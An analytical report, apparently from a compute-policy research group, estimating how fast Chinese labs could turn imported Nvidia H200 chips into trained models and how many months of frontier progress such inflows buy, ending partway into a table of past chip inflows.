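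V4 had a different problem with its experts. The loss repeatedly spiked during training, and rollbacks helped only until the next spike. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It stopped them by no longer updating the router in step with the rest of the network and by suppressing the extreme values directly. V4 also had a new optimiser and several new components, so scale may not have been the only cause.

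Hyper-connections, one of those components, had already failed in deep models. They widen the path that carries information from layer to layer and mix several parallel streams at each layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If each of V4-Pro's 61 layers amplified the signal by 10%, the signal would grow about 335-fold (1.1⁶¹). DeepSeek fixed this by keeping the mixing weights non-negative and making each row and column of them add up to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal. A test on a shallow model could easily have missed the problem, because ten such layers would amplify the signal only 2.6 times.

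Hardware faults increase with the number of chips. If a chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 2,048 has a failure about once a day and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every half hour. Each failure can stop the training run until engineers restart it from a saved copy. Zhao and colleagues worry even more about silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning and the mistake spreads through later calculations. For large Ascend clusters, Cunningham assumes that only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time is spent on useful training.

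DeepSeek designed V3's network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000, citing "policy and regulatory constraints". It therefore had a plan for a cluster eight times as large, but no experience running one. Meituan may have more experience with large clusters. It says LongCat's run on 50,000 chips needed no rollbacks, but nobody outside the company can verify this.

A laboratory can reduce these risks by training a medium-sized model first. A 90-day run on 100,000 H200s would be about 30 times as large as V4-Pro's training run, while a trial run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would occupy the same chips for about two weeks. If the trial revealed a problem like V4's loss spikes, fixing it could take longer, and DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why its remedies work.

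## Turning delivered chips into a training run

Before a laboratory can start even a trial run, it has to pay for its chips, house them, power them and link them into one cluster. Absorption consists of this work and the training that follows. Absorbing 100,000 H200s could take less than six months or more than two and a half years, depending mainly on whether a suitable building is ready and how many of the chips are used for the run.

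### What 100,000 H200s need

An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and companies normally install it in a server with seven others. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* puts a full server's draw at about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers and need about 125 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses would bring the total to about 200 megawatts in a typical Hong Kong data centre, which uses on average 1.62 times as much electricity as the computers inside it.

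The cost depends on where the company buys. According to CNA, a mainland dealer could ask $900,000 per server in October 2026. At that price, the servers alone would cost $11 billion. At the price a year earlier, they would cost less than $4 billion, and a company with an American licence and Beijing's permission should pay closer to that. If the building, cooling and network add $1 billion to $1.5 billion, its whole cluster would cost roughly $5 billion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a 170-megawatt Chinese data centre cost $6.4 billion, including chips. At the same cost per megawatt, 125 megawatts would cost $4.7 billion, which is close to the estimate here.

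The price of electricity hardly affects a training run, though a power shortage can delay one. Drawing 200 megawatts for 90 days uses about 430 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $43 million at ten cents each, or about 1% of the cost of the cluster.

### How long each stage takes

The fastest American build on record is xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis. Nvidia said in October 2024 that the 100,000-chip site took 122 days to build and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI says it then doubled the cluster in another 92 days. It saved time by moving into a disused factory and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. Training can begin before all the chips work together, so getting the full cluster running may have taken longer than 19 days.

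The Chinese projects with known dates are slower. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows another building under construction at Huawei's Horinger site in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects the site's capacity to next increase in the first quarter of 2028, about a year and a half later. DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, would be roughly one gigawatt and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to press reports since the summer of 2026 cited in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

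Both projects depend on Huawei's chips, which are scarce, and Epoch AI accounts for chip supply in its projection. The dates may therefore reflect Huawei's output as much as the speed of Chinese builders, who might work faster if the chips were already available.

Companies seldom disclose when they arranged their financing, but they can arrange it before the chips arrive or during construction. The training stages are easier to date. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 57 days. It released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, less than four weeks after V3, although it had started developing the method behind R1 earlier.

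The table gives a fast and a slow schedule for a laboratory that receives all 100,000 H200s at once. The fast schedule assumes the laboratory already has an empty building with power. The slow one assumes it must construct a building and gives only half its chips to the main run.

| Stage | Fast | Slow | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | Done before delivery | Done during construction | Everything up to installation |
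| Building and power | Ready before delivery | 18 months | Financing, software, preparing data |
| Installing, networking and commissioning | 1 month | 3 months | Software, small tests on the first chips to work |
| Adapting software | Done during installation | Done during construction | Building and installation |
| Trial runs | 2 weeks | 2 months | Installation of the last chips |
| Main run | 3 months | 6 months | Preparing problems for further training |
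| Further training and testing | 1 month | 3 months | Early experiments on the next model |
| Total | 5½ months | 32 months | |

If the chips arrived on 1 January 2027, the laboratory could release a model in mid-June 2027 on the fast schedule and in September 2029 on the slow one. If it had to convert a factory and did so as quickly as xAI, it would finish in mid-September 2027.

On the slow schedule, outsiders would see faster progress rather than a sudden jump. Suppose the laboratory had 10,000 chips before, so the delivery multiplies its compute by about ten. Over 32 months, algorithmic efficiency that triples every year would grow about 19-fold even without the new chips. Adding the chips would raise the laboratory's annual growth in effective compute from 3-fold to about 7-fold.

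Few companies would leave $4 billion of servers in boxes for 18 months. Most would spread them across smaller sites with room and use them to serve customers. A shortage of large buildings would then lead to many small clusters rather than idle chips, and moving the chips to one site later would interrupt those services.

### Ten clusters of 10,000 or one of 100,000

At 40% utilisation, a laboratory with 100,000 H200s can complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A company with 10,000 would need 900 days, by which time the model's design would be badly out of date, so it would train a smaller model instead. Ten such companies could each complete a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Together they would use as much compute as the large laboratory, but much of it would go into ten models of roughly the same quality.

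Dividing the chips among ten laboratories lets the country try more ideas, and since Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, each laboratory can copy what works for the others. This helps algorithmic efficiency, but the country's largest training run is only a tenth as big as it would be if one laboratory had all the chips.

China's H200s are divided in this way. The US allows each company up to 100,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Eastland and Ford report that approvals up to May, which covered both AMD and Nvidia chips, ranged from 43,000 chips for Baidu to 150,000 for Tencent. Those approvals would be enough for a few of the largest companies to each do something close to the 3 × 10²⁶ run. But ByteDance and Tencent each brought only about 10,000 chips into the mainland in August, and Beijing wants most of the rest to stay outside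 it.

The two governments leave these companies few places to put the rest, mainly Hong Kong. By default, Washington refuses licences for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that in November 2026 Washington also made it harder to send advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia and other places where Chinese companies had been renting computing power to train models.

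Hong Kong can't house many of these chips. Its 47 data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, most of it presumably in use already. If one company kept 90,000 H200s there, the chips would need about 112 megawatts, almost a fifth of the total. Five such companies would need nearly all of it. The government awarded a new data-centre cluster to a Chinese operator in March 2026, but the site isn't expected to open until 2029.

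Beijing's rule therefore prevents large clusters mainly because it sends the chips to Hong Kong. Engineers on the mainland could run a training job there without much difficulty. If the city supplied 125 megawatts to a single company, the rule would hardly slow that company.

### Pooling and mixing chips

Beijing could instead tell companies to lend their chips to one laboratory. The American licences might hinder this, since the exporter has to explain how each buyer will screen remote users, but in practice they may not stop anybody. IAPS argues that American exporters can't confirm where chips are once they are in China, and that the chips' owners can quietly redirect them or let others use them. The companies' resistance is probably a bigger obstacle, because each would be giving up scarce chips to train a competitor's model.

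Chips spread across ten cities would also work poorly as one cluster. Suppose ten sites with 10,000 H200s each worked together to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. At 94.4 million tokens per step, the most that V4-Pro's training used, the 100,000 chips would finish the arithmetic for a step in about 0.7 seconds. The sites would then have to combine their adjustments to all 1.6 trillion parameters, which come to 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. A link of one terabit per second would take about 26 seconds to carry them, so the chips would be idle about 97% of the time.

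Engineers can get around this by having the sites exchange adjustments only once every few hundred steps. But the experiments that introduced this approach used far smaller models, and the model can learn less from each step. Moving the servers to one site is simpler. A company's 10,000 H200s fit in 1,250 servers, and trucks could bring ten such batches together within weeks if the site had enough power.

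Combining different chips in one run can also leave the faster chips idle, because a training step ends only when the slowest chip has finished its share. According to DeepSeek's tests, a Huawei 910C does about 60% as much work as an H200. If 50,000 H200s and 50,000 910Cs divided the work equally, the cluster would do as much as 60,000 H200s, so the 910Cs would add only as much as 10,000 more H200s.

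Giving the Huawei chips smaller shares of the work would raise the total to as much as 80,000. But Huawei and Nvidia chips use different links and communication software, and the 910C can't process the 8-bit format DeepSeek trains in. Mixing H200s with older H800s would be much easier, since both belong to the same generation and run the same programs. Import figures therefore understate the size of the run that a company with 10,000 new H200s and a large stock of H800s can do.

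Most companies avoid the mixing problem by giving each make of chip a different job. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. An extra Huawei chip can then help a large training run indirectly by freeing an H200 from serving customers.

### CUDA and CANN

A delivery of H200s can go into use faster than the same compute in Huawei chips, mostly because of software. Nvidia's CUDA has had more than 15 years of refinement and works well with the standard programs for building AI models. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is 12 years younger, and developers complain that it often crashes. When a run on thousands of chips stops, engineers have to find out whether the cause is their own code, the chipmaker's software or a broken chip. With CUDA, someone has usually had the same error and published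 a fix.

Chinese engineers also have much more experience with Nvidia's chips than with Chinese ones. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of the 130 language models they examined, released from 2017 to 2024, on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out only in January 2024. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that most Chinese AI companies still relied on Nvidia for training in August 2026.

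Huawei has tried to make up for this by sending its own engineers to large customers, including Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, to move their training code from CUDA to CANN and keep it running. That helps those customers, but Huawei can hardly station a team with each of the 370 or more customers for its large systems. Even a highly skilled customer can fail, as DeepSeek did when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. But Meituan's LongCat training run on 50,000 domestic chips, if the company's account is accurate, shows that a determined company can now succeed.

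Huawei's chips also need more power for the same work. At Horinger, each megawatt supports about 480 H100-equivalents, compared with 800 for H200 servers. A site for 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts with Huawei's chips instead of 125 with H200s, and so more cooling and electrical equipment.

ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* repeats a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI rates each chip at half an H100, so together they would provide at least 80,000 H100-equivalents. If the site opens in early 2028 and DeepSeek needs another six months for commissioning and training, the resulting model would appear in the second half of 2028. By a rough comparison, a model trained on H200s installed in an existing building in January 2027 would appear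 a year or more earlier.

### Serving users, experiments and the main run

A laboratory that puts all its chips into one run has none left to serve its users or test ideas for the next model. IAPS estimates that a product with a little over 800 million monthly users would use all the chips in the delivery.

Using the chips for other work delays the training run unless the laboratory shrinks it. A run that would take 90 days on all the chips takes 180 days on half of them, and 540 days if customers and experiments take up five-sixths. Further training also needs chips, but much of its reinforcement learning can run on separate machines, including Huawei's, while the H200s start on the next model.

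Beijing's preference for domestic chips in inference should therefore speed up training on the H200s. The millions of weaker Nvidia graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered should also help, if Beijing lets them in. Companies can only partly separate training from inference, because users' demand keeps growing and Huawei can't supply everyone. Some of the new domestic capacity also serves customers abroad. ServerNews describes one such 950DT cluster in the southern city of Shantou, built for about $150 million beside an undersea cable station.

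Chinese AI companies earn much less from their users than American ones do. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese firms have about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That combined revenue reached $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, so the six Chinese firms together would earn around $10 billion a year. A single $5 billion cluster would cost about half of that.

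Low revenue seriously limits start-ups, but it matters less to ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, which can pay for chips from advertising, online retail and games. Start-ups need investors willing to cover losses, as American laboratories did. According to figures cited by Epoch AI, even Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Its investors could point to rapidly growing sales, an argument that Chinese start-ups may find harder to make. Chinese start-ups can also borrow against their servers, as a Shanghai company did with a rack of smuggled or rerouted Blackwell chips.

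Weak revenue can also make more chips available for training, because a company that earns little from each user gives up little money when it moves chips away from serving users. It does risk losing those users to a competitor with a faster product, which is probably why the large internet companies would be slower to move chips than a laboratory like DeepSeek.

### Reasons to expect quick absorption

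Power is China's clearest advantage. The market commentator Heffernan says in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Capacity overstates the steady supply a data centre can draw on, since solar panels and wind turbines don't run all the time. But Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, also describe China's energy as abundant and blame export controls on chips for Huawei's lag. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* draws on their research and also concludes that China's data centres are short of chips rather than electricity. Huawei's Horinger data centre already supplies its computers with more power than 100,000 H200s would need.

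China may also have spare data center buildings. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that as much as 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity stood unused. Xataka has reported on a new building with room for up to a million AI chips. Many of the unused sites may be too small or too poorly connected for a large training run, but a company needs only one suitable site to follow the fast schedule.

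Chinese rules could keep H200s out of some of these buildings. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. That would rule out many sites built by local governments. But a government that had decided to let one laboratory import 100,000 H200s would have a strong reason to grant an exception.

Staff are unlikely to be the main constraint for the largest companies. ByteDance reported in 2024 that it had trained a model on 12,288 Nvidia chips at 55% utilisation, well above the 40% assumed here. Other Chinese teams have trained models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, and they could move their code to H200s at home with few changes. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the new American limits on remote access to hurt China's AI industry in the short term. Companies that lose rented chips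 would want to use any new ones immediately. Most of them would still be scaling from 12,000 chips to 100,000 for the first time, so some delay in commissioning and trial runs is likely.

For one well-funded company with permission to build on the mainland, six to nine months from delivery to release is therefore more plausible than 32 months. If the chips have to stay in Hong Kong, release may take longer than in the slow schedule, because a laboratory that waits for the new cluster there can't start its main run before 2029.

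## Estimating how much progress the compute buys

There is no agreed unit for how much a model improves when a laboratory increases its training compute, and the improvement isn't proportional to the increase. The most convenient substitute is the number of months the world's leading developers, at their usual pace, would take to make the same gain. By that measure, the licensed chips that had entered mainland China by November 2026 were equivalent to a few days of progress. A laboratory that got five times its previous training compute would gain about seven months.

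### The formula and four cases

Suppose that effective compute at the frontier, meaning the training of the most capable models in the world, grows by a factor of g every year. After t years it is gᵗ times as large. An inflow that multiplies a laboratory's usable training compute by k is therefore worth t years of frontier progress when gᵗ = k. Solving for t and converting to months gives

months of frontier progress = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

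The cases below use g = 15 because frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year and, by a common estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold.

| Case | k | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries add 4% to China's stock of chips | 1.04 | 0.17 (about five days) |
| China receives all the chips Washington had approved by May 2026 | 1.44 | 1.6 |
| China's compute rises by 250%, the IAPS figure for the full export cap | 3.5 | 5.6 |
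| One laboratory's training compute grows fivefold | 5 | 7.1 |

The first case assumes 80,000 chips, or 4% of China's stock, which is more than the 30,000 to 60,000 that Beijing had probably admitted. The third is misleading as a national figure because IAPS uses a small projected baseline for 2026. Measured against China's existing stock, the same chips give a k of about 1.44 and a gain of only 1.6 months. The 5.6-month gain applies only to a laboratory or country whose total compute grows 3.5-fold.

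Because the formula uses a logarithm, every doubling adds the same 3.1 months. A laboratory that goes from 20,000 chips to 40,000 gains as much as one that goes from 200,000 to 400,000, though the second needs ten times as many new chips. A tenfold increase adds 10.2 months.

The value of g has to include algorithmic progress because the leading developers improve their methods while they add chips. With hardware growth alone, g would be 5 and the 3.5-fold case would come to 9.3 months, the time the leaders take to increase their physical compute 3.5-fold. Because their methods also improve, they make the same gain in capability in 5.6 months. The value of k excludes the restricted laboratory's own algorithmic progress because it would have made that progress without the chips.

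### How fast the frontier is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Across that interval, the 3.5-fold case would vary only from 6.0 to 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses a growth rate of about 5 times a year.

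Few developers have disclosed their training compute since early 2025, so it is worth looking at other measures of hardware too. They are somewhat slower:

- OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).
- The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.
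- The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year.

Training compute has grown faster than this partly because developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than nine months make little economic sense and expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and the 3.5-fold case would rise to 6.3 months.

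*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a reason to expect a further slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the AI industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once little is left to take, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubles its capital spending every year, and that spending is already near $1 trillion.

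If frontier progress slowed, the same inflow of chips would be worth more months of progress even though the restricted laboratory's model would be no better, because each month would bring less improvement.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

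*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates from the low end of the range. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated 3. The last estimate supports the other two less than it seems to, because it concerns the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, then removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware to reach 3. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, for example if a developer makes it smaller and trains it on more text.

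*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that compute would have to grow about sixfold to match the progress that leading models make in a year from sources other than extra compute. The paper puts models on a single scale of capability, then compares models within three families of Meta's Llama, whose members had the same training recipe but different amounts of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The leading models improved by a further 0.297 units a year that extra compute couldn't explain. Matching that with compute alone would take a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. However, the slopes differ widely between the three families, and the resulting estimates range from 1 to 50.

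Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay, gives a best guess of a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is higher than most earlier estimates partly because it tries to include post-training, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. A more direct comparison in the same essay suggests a gain of only 2- to 5-fold per year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did several years earlier, but it does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

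The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, the paper tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach it and measures how fast that minimum falls. The weighted average of the rates is about 60× a year, and the median is 16×. MIRI expected a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

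A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach some level, the next developer can easily reach it with much less compute. This effect helps explain how laboratories with few chips keep up, but g should describe how fast the leaders become more efficient, so 60 is too high for this formula.

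The table shows the effect of each estimate, with frontier training compute growing fivefold a year throughout.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Months for k = 1.44 | Months for k = 3.5 | Months for k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (*The Price of Progress*) | 1.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 20 (MIRI's expectation) | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
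| 60 (MIRI's weighted average) | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty, but using the highest instead of the lowest only halves the estimated time gained. A sensible range is 3- to 10-fold a year, which makes the 3.5-fold increase in compute equivalent to roughly four to six months of progress.

### Scale and the share of chips used for training

If a method saves proportionally more compute in larger runs, an inflow multiplies effective compute by k¹⁺ᵇ rather than k. The number of months then changes by the same percentage as b. With the working range of −0.1 to 0.1 for b, the 3.5-fold case runs from 5.0 to 6.1 months. (This leaves g at 15, on the assumption that the measured growth of the frontier already includes any such effect.)

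The correction would be much larger if all measured algorithmic progress came from growth in compute, which is an extreme version of what Gundlach and colleagues suggest. A laboratory that increased its compute fivefold would then automatically get the threefold efficiency gain too, and the 3.5-fold case would equal 9.3 months of progress, the same as with hardware growth alone. That figure is an upper limit, because Chinese laboratories already had the methods behind most of this effect before the controls began.

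The training share matters more, and a developer can change it. The value of k is the factor by which a laboratory's total chips grow, multiplied by the new training share and divided by the old one. At OpenAI, research and training took about half of all compute in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024. If the training share in the fivefold case fell from 60% to 50%, k would be 4.2 and the gain would fall from 7.1 months to 6.3. If the laboratory used all the new chips to serve customers, the gain in training would be zero. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which puts pressure on developers to shift chips away from training.

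Beijing's guidance to use H200s for training instead increases the estimated gain. If half of China's existing chips are used for research and training, and all the imported ones are too, deliveries worth 4% of the national stock increase research and training compute by 8%. The gain then doubles from five days to ten. For all the chips approved by May, it rises from 1.6 months to 2.8.

A laboratory could raise k further for a single model by suspending its experiments and using every chip for the final training run. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, so the effect could be large. The laboratory would then have fewer tested ideas for its next model.

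### What this means in benchmark scores

The scale that Ho and colleagues built provides a check on the formula, because it doesn't need a separate value for g. They fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. The curve of score against capability flattens at both ends, since very easy and very hard tests provide little information about a model.

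With their slope of 0.168, a 3.5-fold increase in training compute adds 0.21 units (0.168 × ln 3.5). Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, so the increase is worth 4.6 months of progress, compared with 5.6 in the central case. Given the uncertainty about the slope, it could be worth between 3.3 and 5.5 months. Progress seems to have sped up to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, and at that pace 0.21 units take 3.7 months.

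The 0.21 units are about a fifth of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of that size would roughly double the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled version of the same measure. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 5.6 months of progress is about 6.5 points, or 7 if the pace is 15 points a year. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists the three leading models in September 2026 within 4 points of each other, with GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

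The conversion from months to points is rough. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take nearly seven months. The frontier advances in steps as companies release new models, and recent steps may have been larger than the long-run average. The 14-point rate also includes gains from the rise of reasoning models. Models not trained to reason have improved by only 6 points a year, which would make 5.6 months worth less than 3 points. A laboratory that used its new chips only to train a larger base model might therefore gain less than it expected.

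Developers also get different scores from the same amount of compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and took roughly a fifth as much compute to train, but Ho and colleagues rate it higher, at 2.65 against 2.51. Developers also aim at different skills. Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software-engineering version of the index. If a Chinese laboratory used its new chips mainly to improve coding, programmers could notice a jump immediately that would show up only partly in the overall index.

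### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats an inflow as one larger training run. The same chips also let researchers run more experiments, which should speed up algorithmic progress and raise the estimate. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of Sanderson's team writes that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Barnett's study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that half the innovations needed little compute, which suggests a smaller effect. If more experiments raised a laboratory's efficiency growth from 3x to 4x a year, it would gain 1.3 months for each year the faster growth lasted. The first model after the chips arrive would hardly benefit.

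More reinforcement learning would probably raise the estimate too. Epoch AI cites a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency from the first reasoning models on some tests, equivalent to about 10 months in the formula. The leading Chinese laboratories already have most of that gain because they train reasoning models. More chips would let them train longer on harder problems, but nobody has a good public measure of how much that adds.

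Extra inference compute raises scores without new training. A developer can let a model reason for longer about each question, or generate several answers and choose the best. The gain can appear within days of the chips going into service, but the developer has to spend the extra compute on every question, and the chips it uses aren't available for training.

Data limits lower the estimate. Epoch AI argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so progress at 10 times a year would make V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. American developers spend billions of dollars on data, including problem sets and simulated environments for reinforcement learning, and importing H200s doesn't provide any of it. If a laboratory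 has many more chips but the same data, its larger model will improve less than the formula predicts. It could use some of the chips to generate synthetic text, which would recover part of the loss.

Learning from rivals' models also mostly lowers the estimate, though it is very useful to a laboratory short of chips. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's answers can cut the compute a laboratory needs several times over. This may partly explain why Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, rather than the about 10 months that a tenfold shortage of compute would imply.

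A laboratory doesn't need new chips to copy another model's abilities by training on its outputs. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to smaller models, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. So the laboratory already has most of the benefit of copying before new chips arrive. To surpass the model it is copying, it has to do its own reinforcement learning and build its own data, which take more resources per unit of progress.

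More chips do remove one limit on copying a strong model, because small models learn less from it than larger ones do. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%. A copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A laboratory that had been forced to train very small models would therefore gain more from getting more chips than DeepSeek would.

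For the first model after an inflow of chips, the shortage of data and the limits of copying probably matter more than the benefit of extra experiments, which comes later. The formula therefore probably overestimates the capability of the model itself somewhat, though extra inference compute could make up the difference on benchmarks.

### One delivery or many

An inflow of chips raises a laboratory's capability once, while the frontier keeps advancing. Suppose a restricted laboratory is 12 months behind the leaders. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year for both, but the leaders' compute also grows fivefold every year, while the restricted laboratory's compute stays constant without deliveries. The table shows the restricted laboratory's lag in months.

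| | Before | Right after the first delivery | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deliveries | 12 | 12 | 19.1 | 26.3 |
| One delivery that multiplies compute by 5 | 12 | 4.9 | 12 | 19.1 |
| The same multiple again every year | 12 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

A single delivery of chips that multiplies the laboratory's compute by five offsets exactly one year of the leaders' growth in compute. After that year, the laboratory is as far behind as when it started, though still 7.1 months closer than it would have been without the chips.

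The hardware-only version of the formula, with g = 5, can therefore be used to estimate how long an inflow keeps the gap below its old size if no more chips follow. The result is 9.3 months for a 3.5-fold increase and 2.7 months for China's approved chips. If the laboratory's other chips doubled every year, the 3.5-fold increase would keep the gap below its old size for about 11 months.

If a laboratory takes six to nine months to use new chips to train and release a model, the leaders' training compute grows 2.2 to 3.3 times in the meantime. A 3.5-fold inflow of compute would then do little more than restore the gap that existed when the chips were delivered.

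Repeating the gain requires ever larger shipments. A laboratory that starts with 20,000 H100-equivalents needs 80,000 more to increase its compute fivefold, another 400,000 to do so again a year later and 2 million the year after that. The third shipment would be as large as China's stock at the end of 2025. The leaders' growth may slow for the same reason.

At the national level, even the benefit of a delivery over no delivery shrinks as other chips arrive. The 879,000 chips approved for China would add 44% to its stock of 2 million. If China's factories then added 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 2.2 million in the second, the stock would be 28% larger with the approved chips than without them after one year, and 17% larger after two. The gain from them would fall from 1.6 months of frontier progress to 1.1 and then 0.7.

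A lasting change requires faster growth. Better methods from extra experiments would contribute to that growth, but they spread in both directions. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and American companies can read the papers and download the models that Chinese laboratories publish.

The leaders' growth could also speed up. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to use more copies of the best AI systems in their own research, though in April 2026 it thought the effect was at most noticeable. Some evidence has appeared since. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. If AI assistance doubled the leaders' algorithmic growth to sixfold a year while the restricted laboratory's stayed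 at threefold, a single fivefold delivery would keep the gap below its old size for a little over eight months instead of twelve.

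## What earlier inflows did to the capability gap

China has received several large batches of foreign AI chips since the controls began, and on most measures its best models are still four to eight months behind American ones. No inflow has yet caused a capability jump that stands out in the data, though a small jump would be hard to see.

### What a jump would look like

If an inflow caused a jump, the scores of the best Chinese models would start to rise faster, probably at least six to nine months after the chips arrived, and open-weight developers in other countries would not speed up at the same time. The second condition matters because new methods spread quickly, and a widely adopted method would improve Chinese models even without new chips.

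Only large jumps would pass this test. All 879,000 chips that the US had approved by May 2026 would have been worth about 1.6 months of frontier progress, or roughly 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an April 2026 model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, 152 points, with a range from 148 to 159. A lab whose training compute grew fivefold should gain about 8 points, which would be easier to detect, especially if its next few models kept the gain.

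### Inflows and releases

The table lists the main inflows alongside Chinese model releases. The last column compares one Chinese model from each period with a leading American model of the time. Yi comes from the start-up 01.AI, Qwen from Alibaba, and GLM from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu.

| Period | Chips arriving | Chinese releases | ECI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
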